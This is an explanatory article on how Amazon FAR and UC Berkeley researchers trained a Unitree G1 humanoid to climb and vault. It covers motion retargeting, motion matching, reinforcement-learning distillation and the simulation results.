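# Perceptive Humanoid Parkour: how Amazon FAR and UC Berkeley taught a humanoid robot to run, vault and climb

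## What the robot did and how the system works in outline

Perceptive Humanoid Parkour (PHP) is a control system that lets a small humanoid robot run at obstacles and step over, climb, vault or roll off them. The robot detects the obstacles with its own depth camera, and its movements come from recordings of people. *Perceptive Humanoid Parkour* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the system on a Unitree G1, a commercial robot about 1.3 m tall.

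The robot climbed onto a wall 1.25 m high, 96% of its own height, and then rolled off it. It also cleared two obstacles in a row at about 3 m/s, the first with a cat vault (hands down, legs tucked through between the arms) and the second, higher one with a dash vault (legs first, hands pushing off behind). In a cat vault over a 0.4 m obstacle, Wu and colleagues measured an average speed of 2.53 m/s and a peak of 3.41 m/s. In a third demonstration, the robot crossed a course of several obstacles in one 60-second run without being told which manoeuvre to use where. These recordings all show successes; when the team counted attempts, the robot got up the 1.25 m wall in four out of eight.

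The team posted the paper on arXiv, a preprint server, on 17 February 2026 and revised it on 6 May. It appeared in July in the proceedings of Robotics: Science and Systems, a conference held in Sydney. The work is sometimes mistaken for a March announcement because the press covered it then. The team combines fragments of movement when it prepares the training data. The robot itself runs one neural network and doesn't look anything up in a library of movements. Some coverage got this wrong, including Akanksha Gaur's *AI Enables Humanoid Robot Parkour* (Electronics For You, 6 March 2026), which says the framework combines the fragments "in real time".

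### The team and the robot

Gaur credited Amazon Frontier AI & Robotics (FAR) and UC Berkeley, leaving out Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. The emphasis on Amazon is fair, since all eleven authors list Amazon FAR as an affiliation on the conference paper, and six of them also work or study at a university. Zhen Wu, Xiaoyu Huang and Lujie Yang contributed equally as first authors. In a job advertisement, *Applied Scientist, FAR (Frontier AI & Robotics)*, Amazon describes the team's work as foundation models for robots, which are large networks trained broadly and then put to many uses. Two of the team's leaders on the paper, Pieter Abbeel and Rocky Duan, joined Amazon in 2024 when it hired the founders of Covariant, a startup that makes AI software for warehouse robots, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon hires founders of AI robotics startup Covariant* (2024).

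The robot is an off-the-shelf product. Unitree, its maker, lists the G1 at about 35 kg and from $13,500. The entry model has 23 joints and does not allow buyers to develop their own software for it. The robot in the paper has 29, which is what Unitree's figures give for the G1 EDU, the version open to developers, once the buyer adds two joints at the waist and two in each wrist. (The 96% depends on which height one takes. Unitree's *G1 Brochure* (2025) has about 130 cm, the website 1,320 mm, and on the second figure the wall comes to just under 95%.)

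The G1 carries an Intel RealSense depth camera and a laser scanner, but PHP uses only the camera. Wu and colleagues had no robot hands or grippers strong enough to test on edges and bars, so they could not try hanging manoeuvres or walls taller than the robot.

### What the operator decides and what the policy decides

A person steers the robot throughout using only velocity commands, which specify speed and direction. In most of the training data, the commands used one of two speeds, 1 m/s or 2 m/s, and one of five directions from 90° left to 90° right. The policy, the neural network that controls the robot's joints, determines whether the robot steps, climbs, vaults or rolls.

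Amazon FAR put a simulated version of the robot on the project's web page. One key moves the robot forward, two turn it and another switches between low and high speed. There is no key for climbing, which the robot handles itself. The player lines the robot up with an obstacle, runs it forward and holds the forward key until the robot is back on the ground.

So the robot is less autonomous than it might seem. The operator picks the route and therefore the obstacles. The operator's choice of speed also narrows the choice of manoeuvre, because Wu and colleagues assigned a different skill or style to each combination of speed and obstacle height. The robot climbs a 76 cm block one way at 1 m/s and another way at 2 m/s, and the slow set contains no vaults. That still leaves the policy a lot to do. It has to determine the shape and height of the obstacle ahead, select a suitable manoeuvre and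 time it correctly as the robot approaches. During one run, people shifted several obstacles by about half a metre, and the robot altered its approach and carried on. But the policy responds only to geometry, so it cannot identify an object or determine whether the robot should climb on it.

### From camera image to joint movement

The policy receives the velocity command, proprioception and a depth image many times a second. Proprioception is the robot's sense of its own body, and here it includes the angle and speed of every joint, the tilt and rotation speed of the pelvis, and the last action the policy took. Each pixel in the depth image holds a distance instead of a colour. PHP's depth images are only 58 by 87 pixels, which is enough to show a box and its top edge.

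Out of the policy come 29 joint position targets, one angle for each joint. These are not quite orders to move to a given pose. Zhuang, Yao and Zhao (2024), in *Humanoid Parkour Learning*, set out the arrangement clearly for an earlier robot, the Unitree H1. Their network sent new targets 50 times a second, and the motors, 1,000 times a second, turned the latest target into a torque (a turning force) by a fixed rule:

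torque = kp × (target angle − actual angle) − kd × joint speed

The rule makes each joint behave like a spring with a damper, where kp is the stiffness and kd the damping. For the H1's knee, kp was 320 and kd was 4. If the knee is still and the target is half a radian (about 29°) away, the motor produces 160 newton-metres of torque. A more distant target produces more torque, up to a limit of 300 newton-metres. A policy can therefore produce a large torque by setting the target well past the position the joint is meant to reach. PHP's actions are targets of the same kind, and it depends on this effect when climbing.

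The policy is trained by reinforcement learning (RL), which is trial and error with a numerical reward. The trials take place in simulation, a physics program in which falls cause no damage and thousands of robots can practise at once. Wu and colleagues ran 16,384 in parallel. Simulation also provides information that a real robot cannot measure directly, such as its exact position and the exact height of the ground around it.

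The RL algorithm is PPO (proximal policy optimization). After each batch of trials, it estimates whether each action led to more reward than expected and makes the better actions more likely. These estimates are noisy, and a large change based on a few lucky trials can ruin a working policy. PPO therefore stops rewarding a change once an action's probability has moved more than a set fraction from its value before the batch. Both groups set this fraction at 20%.

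### The pipeline

The team trained the robot in five steps. First, they retargeted recordings of people, converting them into movements that suit the G1's body, to produce short skill clips, each with a matching obstacle. Second, they used motion matching, a technique from video games, to join the clips to stretches of walking and running, giving a vault that lasts a second or two many different run-ups and an exit. Third, they trained expert policies in simulation, each of which learned one skill by following these movements using exact ground heights and positions. The real robot lacks that information, so the fourth step was to distill the experts into a single student policy whose only view of its surroundings comes from the depth camera. The student practised all the skills, learning both from the actions the experts would have taken in its place (a method called DAgger) and from rewards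 for success, using the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. Finally, the team copied the student onto the G1 and ran it with no further training, which is called zero-shot transfer.

### Why parkour is hard for a humanoid

Four-legged robots were doing parkour several years before this work, and many of them learned it from scratch with a well-designed reward. Wu and colleagues argue that this approach scales poorly to humanoids, which have far more joints to coordinate.

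Much of the difficulty comes from forces that are large and brief. To pull itself onto a wall, the robot needs a burst of torque that lasts only a few time steps, and if the burst is slightly too weak, the torso stays below the edge. A controller can therefore have a small average error and still fail every time. This matters for training because the obvious way to teach a policy from an expert is to penalise its average error.

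Contact is the next difficulty. When climbing, a robot puts weight on its hands and knees as well as its feet, in a particular order, and each new contact changes how the next push will move the body. The hands have to land in the right place, but the camera's information about where that is arrives late. The team trained the policy to handle delays of 60 to 80 milliseconds, during which the robot travels 18 to 24 cm at 3 m/s.

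Copying people could avoid these problems, but there are few recordings to copy. Capturing fast movement with heavy contact takes special equipment and careful cleanup, so datasets often hold only one or two examples of a skill, each a few seconds long. PHP's parkour clips total about 66 seconds, including 1.5 seconds of the cat vault, compared with more than eight minutes of standing, walking and running. A single recording of a vault also shows only one approach, with one foot leading from one distance, and a robot on a real course will nearly always arrive differently.

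*Deep Whole-body Parkour* (Zhuang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research as divided between robots that see the terrain but use only their feet, and robots that reproduce complicated human movements without taking account of their surroundings. Like PHP, the paper's own system, from January 2026, was an attempt to combine the two approaches.

### Parkour without human movement

The best-known humanoid parkour predates these systems. Boston Dynamics filmed its Atlas robot running through obstacle courses in its own laboratory, but engineers had put great effort into planning the moves in advance. Zhuang, Yao and Zhao thought the result most likely worked only with the obstacles in that order. In June 2024 they proposed a more general method that used no human movement.

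The researchers trained the H1, a larger robot with 19 joints, in three stages. It first learned to walk on ground covered in fractal noise, a fine random roughness. A robot that drags its feet trips on such ground, so the H1 learned to lift its feet without a specific reward for doing so. In the second stage, it used exact ground heights to practise on ten types of obstacle at ten levels of difficulty. It moved up a level when it got safely through most of a section and down when it fell early on. In the last stage, the researchers used DAgger to transfer these skills to a policy that used depth-camera images instead.

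In simulation, policies trained on rough ground cleared the hardest hurdles in all ten runs, compared with two in ten for policies rewarded for keeping their feet in the air. The real H1 jumped onto a 0.42 m platform, leapt 0.8 m gaps and ran at 1.8 m/s. A person steered by joystick while the policy selected the manoeuvres. PHP inherits this split between operator and policy, along with the depth camera and the teacher with privileged information.

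The platform, though, was less than a quarter of the height of the H1, which stands about 1.8 m tall. The reward partly explains this. It penalised collisions and moving the arm joints away from their resting position, which is reasonable for a robot that jumps but discourages it from learning to climb with its hands. Better rewards might have helped, but a test by Wu and colleagues suggests that the reward was not the only problem. They trained a simulated G1 by reward alone, with no human movement to follow, on obstacles that grew gradually from 0.3 m to 1 m, and gave it exact ground heights in place of a camera. It cleared a 36 cm obstacle every time but never cleared a 58 cm one. It kept trying to step up with its feet and did not learn to support its weight with its arms.

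## Preparing human movements for the robot

Everything PHP does at an obstacle goes back to about 66 seconds of recorded human movement. Wu and colleagues divide these clips into twelve entries by manoeuvre, obstacle height and speed:

| Manoeuvre | 1 m/s | 2 m/s | 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step, 36 cm | 2.2 s | 1.6 s | – |
| Climb, 58 cm | 12.1 s | 6.1 s | – |
| Climb, 76 cm | 8.8 s | 4.4 s | – |
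| Climb, 94 cm | 10.3 s | 5.2 s | – |
| Climb, 125 cm | – | 5.9 s | – |
| Dash vault | – | 5.0 s | – |
| Speed vault | – | 3.1 s | – |
| Cat vault | – | – | 1.5 s |

A further 495.5 seconds cover standing, walking and running at 0.8 to 3.5 m/s. Climbs take up 52.8 of the 66 seconds and the three vaults only 9.6. (In a speed vault, the runner plants one hand on the obstacle and swings the legs across.) Each combination of speed and height has its own skill or style, but the fast climbs at 58, 76 and 94 cm last almost exactly half as long as the slow ones. This could be because one recording was played at double speed, or because each slow entry contains two clips and each fast entry one. Wu and colleagues do not explain the difference.

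*Perceptive Humanoid Parkour* (PHP) also does not name the performers or the source of the recordings. The best clue is OmniRetarget, the software that converted the clips for the G1, because all nine of its authors also worked on PHP. The climbing motions in *OmniRetarget* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) came from about an hour of in-house motion capture, which tracks a performer's joints with cameras or sensors. The flat-ground motions came from LAFAN1, a public dataset, and one wall flip came from a commercial animation library. PHP's clips may well have the same origins, but the paper does not confirm this or say whether a trained athlete performed them.

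### Why scaling a person down fails

A recording gives the positions of points on the body, such as the wrists, knees and heels, many times a second. The simplest way to fit them to the G1 is to multiply every position by the ratio of the robot's height to the person's. In the IEEE RAS interview *Lujie Yang on Teaching Humanoid Robots by Preserving Interactions*, Yang gives the example of a 1.8 m person and a 1.3 m robot, for which the ratio is 0.72.

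Suppose a person is carrying a box 40 cm wide, with one hand on each side. Scaling brings the hands to 29 cm apart but doesn't shrink the box, so each of the robot's hands ends up more than 5 cm inside it. Similarly, hands that rested on a ledge 1 m high end up below it, at 72 cm. Even if the wall is shrunk too, the robot's hands may still miss the ledge when its feet are in the right place, because its limbs do not have human proportions.

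Typical errors include a hand or knee passing into a solid object (penetration), a foot sliding along the ground when it should stay planted (foot skating), and a hand hovering a few centimetres above the surface it should be pressing on, which leaves the body unsupported. These errors cause problems in RL because the policy earns reward for matching the clip, but the simulator prevents a hand from entering a box, and a robot can't lift its weight with an arm that touches nothing.

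### The interaction mesh

OmniRetarget preserves the spatial relations between the body and its surroundings but lets the pose change to suit the robot. For each frame, the software combines key points on the person's body with random points on the surfaces of the ground and the obstacle, which it samples more densely than the body. It then connects neighbouring points into a web of tetrahedra (solids with four corners), called the interaction mesh. A matching mesh for the robot replaces each point on the person's body, such as the hand, with the corresponding point on the robot.

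The software describes every point by its place among its neighbours:

offset = position of the point − average position of its neighbours

Take a hand resting on a ledge. Its neighbours in the mesh can include points on the ledge itself, and the offset then records where the hand is relative to the ledge. If the robot's hand drifts 10 cm away while its neighbours stay put, the offset changes by 10 cm. For each frame, the software looks for the robot pose that minimises

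sum over all points of |person's offset − robot's offset|² + a penalty for moving far from the previous pose

The pose must also meet four hard constraints:

- No part of the robot may pass into the ground or an obstacle.
- Every joint must stay within its range.
- No joint may exceed its speed limit between one frame and the next.
- A planted foot must stay where it was. The software treats a foot as planted when the person's foot moves horizontally at less than 1 cm/s.

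The software works through the clip one frame at a time, starting each search from the pose it found for the previous frame. Each search takes up to ten small steps, and each step approximates the curved boundaries of the constraints with straight ones. This approximation sometimes lets a hand or foot sink slightly into a surface. Yang and colleagues leave that error for RL to correct.

The constraints do not require the hands to touch anything. A hand on the ledge gives a lower sum than a hand 3 cm above it, but both are allowed. The constraints also leave out mass, force and torque, so a clip can satisfy all of them and still show a movement that the robot's motors could not produce.

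The same procedure can produce several robot motions from one recording. The user raises or deepens the platform in the robot's mesh, leaves the person's mesh unchanged and solves again. Wu and colleagues do not say whether they produced any of PHP's climbing heights this way.

### Tests against older methods

Yang and colleagues compared OmniRetarget with three other methods. Two of them, PHC and GMR, move the robot's body points as close as possible to the scaled human ones. The third is part of VideoMimic, a system that Allshire, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Imitation Enables Contextual Humanoid Control*, built to learn from video. It penalises collisions and sliding feet but does not rule them out. On motions that involve climbing and other contact with terrain, the averages were:

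| | PHC | GMR | VideoMimic | OmniRetarget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time with penetration | 66% | 91% | 83% | 1% |
| Greatest depth of penetration | 7.7 cm | 5.7 cm | 6.0 cm | 1.4 cm |
| Share of time planted feet slide | 15% | 4% | 14% | 0% |
| Share of intended contact kept | 45% | 67% | 47% | 72% |
| Success of trained policies | 53% | 79% | 52% | 95% |

For the last row, Yang and colleagues trained policies on each method's clips with identical settings and tested them in simulation. The policies trained on OmniRetarget's clips failed completely on one climbing motion, while those trained on GMR's clips failed completely on four. Yang and colleagues think their simple form of RL caused the OmniRetarget failure, not the clip.

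A high contact score doesn't by itself mean the retargeting is good. In the box-carrying task, GMR kept the hands in contact 99% of the time, the best score of the four methods, but largely because it put them inside the box, by up to 8.5 cm on average. Its policies succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 82% for OmniRetarget's. On flat ground, the choice of method made no difference to success. Policies trained on Unitree's published version of LAFAN1, in which the feet slide 6% of the time, succeeded every time, and so did those trained on OmniRetarget's version. Good retargeting seems to help mainly when the robot has to touch something other than the floor, which is most of what PHP's parkour clips show.

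The developers ran the comparison themselves, although they adjusted the rival methods to improve on their default settings. They also ran policies trained on OmniRetarget's clips on a real G1, which climbed a 0.9 m platform and completed the wall flip in five out of five attempts. These policies followed the clip without a camera. The paper won Best Conference Paper and Best Paper on Robot Manipulation and Locomotion at ICRA 2026, a leading robotics conference.

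### The work done by hand

Some of the preparation is still manual. For every parkour clip, someone at Amazon FAR fitted a box to the movement so that the robot's hands and feet met its surfaces in the right places. Wu and colleagues say that fitting each box takes minutes and that a new skill typically needs only one or two clips. They do not count this as extra work, since RL training requires an obstacle anyway.

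Perceptive Humanoid Parkour describes fitting the box after it describes the retargeting, but does not say whether the same box supplied the obstacle points for the interaction mesh. If the box was fitted after the retargeting, it could hide some errors. A person who places the top of the box where the hands come to rest removes any error that is the same throughout the clip, but an error that differs between the hands and the feet would remain.

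The team also marked the frames where each manoeuvre starts and ends. The movement between these marks has to play without a break, because a cut halfway over a wall would leave the robot without support. A run-up can join the clip in the approach just before the start mark. Finally, the team doubled the data without another recording by mirroring every clip, so that a vault led by the right leg also yields one led by the left.

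### Ordinary video as a source

People film far more movement than they record with motion capture. Allshire and colleagues collected 123 casual smartphone videos and used software to estimate both the person's movement and the shape of the surroundings. Video from a single camera doesn't show whether a scene is small and close or large and far away, so the software used typical human height to set the scale. It then turned each scene into a solid surface for the simulator. Each video therefore supplies both the movement and the obstacle, so nobody has to fit a box to represent the obstacle. The finished policy controlled a real G1 as it went up and down stairs, crossed rough slopes and sat down on chairs.

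The videos contain no vaults. Stairs appear in 88 of them, and the rest show people sitting, standing up or stepping across low obstacles. The reconstruction software often produced two copies of the same surface as its estimate of the camera position drifted. It sometimes placed the person's feet below the ground because it could not refine the positions of moving points. It also sometimes smoothed away the edges of narrow stairs, and the team discarded those videos. Policies learned much less from the videos unless they had first been trained on motion-capture clips, and the final policy's movements were sometimes jerky.

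A robot can recover from a slightly misplaced foot on a staircase, as VideoMimic's robot once did by hopping on one leg. It has less room for error when it pulls itself up by its hands. Yang and colleagues found that policies trained on poor climbing clips often never succeeded, whereas most policies trained on poor clips of carrying boxes succeeded at least some of the time. For PHP's skills, a few seconds of accurate recording are probably more useful than a large collection of phone videos.

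### A dispute over reference quality

Video can still be used for vaults if someone repairs it. For *Light-Loco-Parkour* (August 2026), Chen, Li and colleagues started with short Internet videos of people climbing and vaulting. They estimated the movements with software, retargeted them with GMR and manually placed an obstacle where the hands and feet seemed to make contact. They think this manual step limits how fast they can add skills, while Wu and colleagues consider their own box fitting a small overhead. A few minutes per clip is little work for twelve entries but would be a lot for thousands.

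Chen and colleagues then compared three ways of producing references for their own robot, which is 90 cm tall. OmniRetarget did badly. In the climb, it kept the robot from passing into the obstacle, but the hands and feet hovered above the surface. In the speed vault, the body jumped from one side of the box to the other without crossing the space between. Chen and colleagues concluded that no humanoid with real motors could follow such a vault and that it was useless for training. In their own method, a simulated robot learns to imitate the faulty clip, with an added reward for touching the obstacle. The robot's recorded movement then becomes the new reference.

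The finding about hovering is easy to believe, because OmniRetarget has no constraint against it, and in its developers' own tests more than a quarter of the intended contact with terrain was missing. But RL can easily correct a small gap by teaching the robot to lower its hands onto the wall. Under the formula that Wu and colleagues used, a robot whose tracked body parts are all 3 cm from the reference loses only 1% of the reward for position.

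A jump through the box is much more serious, because a robot half a metre from the reference loses 94% of that reward. The jump is also harder to explain, because OmniRetarget's speed limits should prevent it, though Chen and colleagues do not say what limits they set.

PHP shows that Chen and colleagues' verdict does not hold for OmniRetarget's references in general. Using policies derived from such references, a real G1 speed-vaulted over an obstacle at about 3 m/s, climbed a 58 cm block in all ten trials and completed a cat vault in six of eight. Chen and colleagues scored the references with ticks and crosses, gave no measurements of the gaps and reported no policy trained on OmniRetarget's output.

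The source material probably accounts for much of the disagreement. Yang told IEEE RAS that OmniRetarget assumes the original movement is accurate and cannot yet recognise when a hand is on the wrong side of an object. In their paper, Yang and colleagues had already suggested solving for the whole clip at once, instead of frame by frame, to cope better with noisy sources such as video. Chen and colleagues used OmniRetarget with a noisy source of this kind and a robot half the height of a 1.8 m person.

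PHP may have succeeded despite faults in its reference clips. In three of eight attempts at the 1.25 m wall, the robot's wrist failed to support its weight. Wu and colleagues attribute this to hardware limits, but a clip in which the hands never fully take the load could also have contributed. Testing this would require retraining PHP on clips from another retargeting method, which neither group has reported doing.

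## Joining short clips into long runs

The parkour clips show only a few of the ways a robot can approach an obstacle. Wu and colleagues created more approaches by joining the clips to pieces of the walking and running recordings. They used motion matching, a technique game developers invented for a similar problem.

### From game characters to robots

A game character has to respond when the player moves the stick, whatever pose it is in. One way to do this is to make separate animations for starting, stopping and turning, and specify which can follow which. In 2015 Michael Büttner and Simon Clavet presented an alternative they had developed for the game *For Honor*. In his 2016 talk *Motion Matching and The Road to Next-Gen Animation*, Clavet explained that his team captured five or ten minutes of a person running around and loaded the whole recording. While the game runs, the software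 keeps searching the recording for the frame that best fits both the character's current pose and the path the player wants. It jumps to that frame, plays on from there and hides the jump with a short blend.

Motion matching only plays back what is in the recording. Ubisoft's *Introducing Learned Motion Matching* gives the example of a library with separate animations of walking and drinking, which the technique cannot combine to make a character drink while walking. Similarly, it cannot give PHP a new kind of vault or adapt a climb to a higher wall. It can only vary what happens before and after the recorded manoeuvre.

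The technique's usual drawback is memory use. *Learned Motion Matching* (Holden, Kanoun and colleagues, 2020) replaced the stored recordings with neural networks because the data for a large game can run to hundreds of megabytes. At an assumed 50 frames a second, the table that PHP's software searches would take up only about 6 megabytes, including mirrored clips. The team also does all the searching before training starts, so search speed hardly matters.

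Bergamin, Clavet and colleagues had already combined motion matching with RL in *DReCon* (2019). A player steered a motion-matching system, and a physically simulated character learned to follow the movements the system produced. PHP, by contrast, uses motion matching only to prepare training data. According to Wu and colleagues, roboticists had previously applied motion matching only to fairly simple movements of four-legged robots.

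### Describing a frame with 27 numbers

To compare frames, the software needs a short description of each one. PHP uses 27 numbers, essentially the same ones as Holden and colleagues:

- Twelve describe the path over the next second. They give the body's position on the ground and the direction it faces at 0.33, 0.67 and 1 second ahead, with two numbers for each position and two for each direction.
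- Twelve describe the feet, with three numbers for the position of each foot and three for its velocity.
- Three give the velocity of the root, a point at the pelvis that stands for the position of the whole body.

The software measures everything relative to the body, so a person walking north can match a robot walking east.

It then describes the current situation with the same 27 numbers, which form the query. The feet and root velocity come from the current pose, and the future path comes from the velocity command. The best match is the frame with the smallest total difference:

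best frame = the frame in the search window that minimises |query − frame|²

The software subtracts each of the frame's 27 numbers from the matching number in the query, squares the differences and adds them up. The search window is the part of the library it may choose from at that moment. The software repeats the search at regular intervals and whenever the command changes significantly.

The 27 numbers do not include the arms, the hands or the obstacle. Leaving out the hands does little harm because the software enters a parkour clip during the run-up, before the hands touch anything. Because the obstacle is also left out, the search cannot choose a manoeuvre to suit it. The team specifies the manoeuvre when it generates a run, and the obstacle comes with the clip.

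### Turning a command into a path

A command such as "2 m/s, straight ahead" gives a speed, but the query needs positions. Nobody changes speed instantly, so the software assumes that the velocity moves towards the target like a critically damped spring. *Spring-It-On* (2021), a tutorial for game developers, derives the formulas and explains that such a spring reaches its target as fast as it can without oscillating. After t seconds:

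velocity = target + (j0 + j1 × t) × e^(−yt)

Here j0 is the current velocity minus the target, and j1 is the current acceleration plus y × j0. The damping, y, sets how quickly the body responds. Integrating the velocity over time gives the distance covered:

position = target × t + j0/y + j1/y² − ((j0 + j1 × t)/y + j1/y²) × e^(−yt)

For example, suppose a robot is moving at a steady 1 m/s when the command changes to 2 m/s. Wu and colleagues do not publish their damping value, so this example assumes 4 per second. Then j0 is −1, j1 is −4, and the formula for position simplifies to 2t − 0.5 + (0.5 + t) × e^(−4t).

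| Time ahead | Predicted speed | Predicted position |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 s | 1.38 m/s | 0.38 m |
| 0.67 s | 1.75 m/s | 0.92 m |
| 1.00 s | 1.91 m/s | 1.53 m |

The robot would cover 1 m in that second if it stayed at 1 m/s, and 2 m if it could switch to 2 m/s at once. The predicted distance falls between the two.

The software applies the same spring to the direction the body faces. With the same damping, a robot told to turn 45° would have turned about 17°, 34° and 41° at those same three times.

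### Choosing between two frames

Suppose the library has two candidate frames. In frame A, the person speeds up a little more gently than the command requires. In frame B, the person follows almost exactly the right path but has the opposite leg in front. The figures for both frames are invented, and the example leaves out the other 21 numbers.

| | Query | Frame A | Frame B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position at 0.33 s | 0.38 m | 0.36 m | 0.39 m |
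| Position at 0.67 s | 0.92 m | 0.85 m | 0.93 m |
| Position at 1.00 s | 1.53 m | 1.42 m | 1.52 m |
| Left foot, ahead of pelvis | 0.20 m | 0.15 m | −0.20 m |
| Right foot, ahead of pelvis | −0.20 m | −0.18 m | 0.20 m |
| Root speed | 1.0 m/s | 1.1 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| Sum of squared differences | | 0.03 | 0.32 |

The software picks frame A. Frame B's path is off by only a centimetre at each point, but each foot is 40 cm from where it should be, which adds 0.16 per foot. A jump to frame B would make the legs swap places almost instantly. (The mirrored copy of frame B has its legs the right way round and would score 0.0003, beating frame A easily. Mirroring the library doubles the chance of finding a frame with the correct foot in front.)

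The sum mixes metres with metres per second, which can distort the result. A difference of 0.5 m/s in the speed of a swinging foot counts as much as a foot half a metre out of place. Holden and colleagues therefore divide each feature by its standard deviation, or typical spread, across the library. Wu and colleagues borrow their features but do not mention this scaling or show it in their formula.

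### Walk, manoeuvre, walk

In every run in PHP's training data, the robot starts from standing, walks or runs for a while, performs one parkour manoeuvre and goes back to walking or running. Before and after the manoeuvre, the software searches only the locomotion recordings.

To begin the manoeuvre, the software searches a short stretch of the parkour clip called the entry window. The window ends at the frame the team marked as the start of the manoeuvre, and its length depends on the skill. For a vault, it covers the last few steps before take-off. The software picks the best frame in the window, then plays the clip from there to the end mark without searching again.

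The software can then place the obstacle. Suppose a vault clip runs at 50 frames a second, the performer moves at 2 m/s, and the entry window covers frames 20 to 60. If the best match is frame 25, where the box is 1.8 m ahead of the performer, the software puts the box 1.8 m ahead of the robot. If the best match is frame 50, half a second later, the software puts the box 0.8 m ahead. In both cases the hands will land on the box where they did in the original clip. In training, the box is there from the start of the run, so a policy with a camera can see it during the approach.

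Placing the obstacle last saves a lot of planning, because Wu and colleagues can move the box to wherever the robot ends up. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATHLETE*, used a related method to teach a humanoid to play tennis, joining public recordings of walking and running to strokes taken from a ten-minute video. They first fixed a target point for the ball and chose a stroke to suit it. The software then had to plan a run that would bring the robot to the right place, facing the right way and at the right speed, to begin that stroke.

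Sending every manoeuvre through walking or running also limits the number of joins. Linking each of the twelve parkour entries directly to every other would require 132 kinds of transition. PHP needs only twelve transitions in and twelve out, and a new skill adds one of each. But the data contain no direct transition from one manoeuvre to another, such as a vault that lands straight into a climb.

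### Smoothing the joins

Even the best match is rarely exact, so a jump between frames would make the joints twitch. PHP prevents this with inertialization, which *Half Pound Filter for Real-Time Animation Blending* (2026) calls the industry standard for high-performance transitions in animation. It comes from *Gears of War 4*, whose developers wanted to avoid computing two animations at once during a blend. According to Bollo's *High Performance Animation in Gears of War 4* (2017), the game records how far the old pose is from the new one and how fast the old one is moving, then switches immediately to the new animation. It adds the difference to the new animation and fades it to zero.

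PHP fades out the difference with the spring from the path formula, but with a target of zero. Suppose the knee is bent 10° more in the old frame than in the new one and is moving at the same speed in both. With an assumed damping of 20 per second, the difference falls to 4.1° after 0.1 seconds and 0.2° after 0.3 seconds. Bollo used a polynomial curve designed to prevent overshoot. A spring is simpler to program, but *Spring-It-On* warns that it can easily overshoot when the two movements differ in speed.

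Blending can also bring back errors that retargeting removed. If a planted foot is 4 cm further forward in the old frame than in the new one, fading out the difference drags the foot 4 cm along the floor. Game developers often lock the foot in place afterwards, but Wu and colleagues describe no such step. Tian and colleagues found that sudden jumps in the motion and other faults can remain after blending. They trained a simulated robot to imitate the joined movements and used its resulting movements as the new reference, much as Chen and colleagues did to repair their video clips. PHP trains its experts directly on the blended movements and relies on RL to handle any faults.

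### Varying the approach and the obstacle

Each command in the walking phase combines one of the two speeds with one of the five directions, which are 45° apart. During the manoeuvre, the command is to go straight at the same speed as before. Afterwards, the robot continues for two seconds before it stops. The software records the command and the pose at every time step, so the policy can learn which movements go with which commands.

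The approach lasts between 0.1 and 3 seconds, with durations spaced 0.3 seconds apart on average. That would give about ten approaches per combination of skill and direction, or roughly a hundred runs per skill if the team used every direction and both mirror images. Wu and colleagues do not give the total.

Changing the length of the run-up also changes the robot's steps. In one pair of examples, the robot approaches from 3.9 m and from 4.8 m, and the search selects different sequences of steps, so the robot reaches the obstacle with a different leg in front. Varying the run-up also prevents the policy from learning to jump without perceiving the obstacle. If every run-up lasted two seconds, the policy could learn to jump after two seconds, or after a certain number of steps, and would then do well in training but fail on any other course.

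The team also varies the obstacle's width from the minimum the movement needs up to 1.5 m, changes its other dimensions by up to 5 cm, and rotates it by up to 45° in either direction. They place boxes of random size near the route so the policy learns to ignore objects that are not in its way.

The reference motion stays the same when the box changes. Wu and colleagues leave the adjustment to RL, which works for small changes because an error of a few centimetres reduces the robot's reward very little. In *Gears of War 4*, by contrast, animators marked key points in a vault, and the software bent the character's path so that these points lined up with the actual obstacle.

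Rotation is harder for the policy to handle. If the box turns by 45° about the middle of its front edge, a hand 20 cm to one side of the middle meets the edge 20 cm sooner than in the clip, and a hand the same distance to the other side meets it 20 cm later.

### Scores in simulation

To measure how much each part of the system contributes, Wu and colleagues ran a standard test in simulation. The robot is told to go forward at a fixed speed toward a single obstacle of known height, which is turned at a random angle (apparently up to 20°). The starting distance is also random, between 1.5 and 3 m at 1 m/s and between 3 and 4.5 m at 2 m/s. To succeed, the robot must get past the obstacle and travel another 1.5 m within a time limit without falling. Each combination of speed and height is one task. The team created 100 instances of the obstacle per task, each with a different starting distance,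 and ran five trials on each, for a total of 500 trials per task.

The table gives the share of trials that succeeded. The full system appears twice because Wu and colleagues report it in two comparisons. A dash means the comparison did not include the task.

| | 1 m/s, 36 cm | 1 m/s, 58 cm | 1 m/s, 76 cm | 1 m/s, 94 cm | 2 m/s, 36 cm | 2 m/s, 58 cm | 2 m/s, 76 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
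| Full system, first comparison | 100% | 99% | 95% | – | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| Full system, second comparison | – | 99% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 90% |
| Clips not joined | 6% | 2% | 0% | – | 37% | 27% | 7% |
| Shortest and longest approaches only | – | 99% | 62% | 64% | 98% | 60% | 58% |
| Random half of the data | – | 95% | 32% | 57% | 99% | 85% | 81% |

The full system does very well on these tasks, which leave out the 1.25 m wall and the cat vault. The robot always climbed the highest obstacle here, a 94 cm block, at 1 m/s but failed on the 76 cm one in 5% of trials. Each height has its own clip, and some clips may be easier to perform.

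At 2 m/s, the full system scores 99% and 95% in the first comparison but 98% and 90% in the second. Wu and colleagues do not explain the difference. Chance could account for it, because the five trials on each obstacle share a starting distance and so provide less information than five independent trials would. A copying error is also possible, since the first comparison has the same three scores at 2 m/s as at 1 m/s. The discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusions below.

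### What happens without the joins

The team trained one variant on the same locomotion recordings and parkour clips without joining them. Success fell to between 0% and 37%. The robot typically walked up to the obstacle and then failed to climb or jump. It did best at 2 m/s, perhaps because momentum carried it over some obstacles.

Wu and colleagues give two reasons for the collapse. The policy was not trained on the transition from walking into a manoeuvre, and its walking data contained no obstacles, so it could not learn to prepare for one. The test removed both the transitions and the obstacles, so it can't show which matters more. Knowing this would be useful because placing boxes ahead of the robot in ordinary walking data is much easier than joining clips.

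Two other variants kept the joins but reduced the variety of approaches. One used only the shortest and longest approach distances, and the other used a random half of the data. Both still managed the easier tasks, including the 58 cm climb at 1 m/s. On the 76 cm climb at that speed, success fell from 95% to 62% with only the extreme distances and to 32% with half the data.

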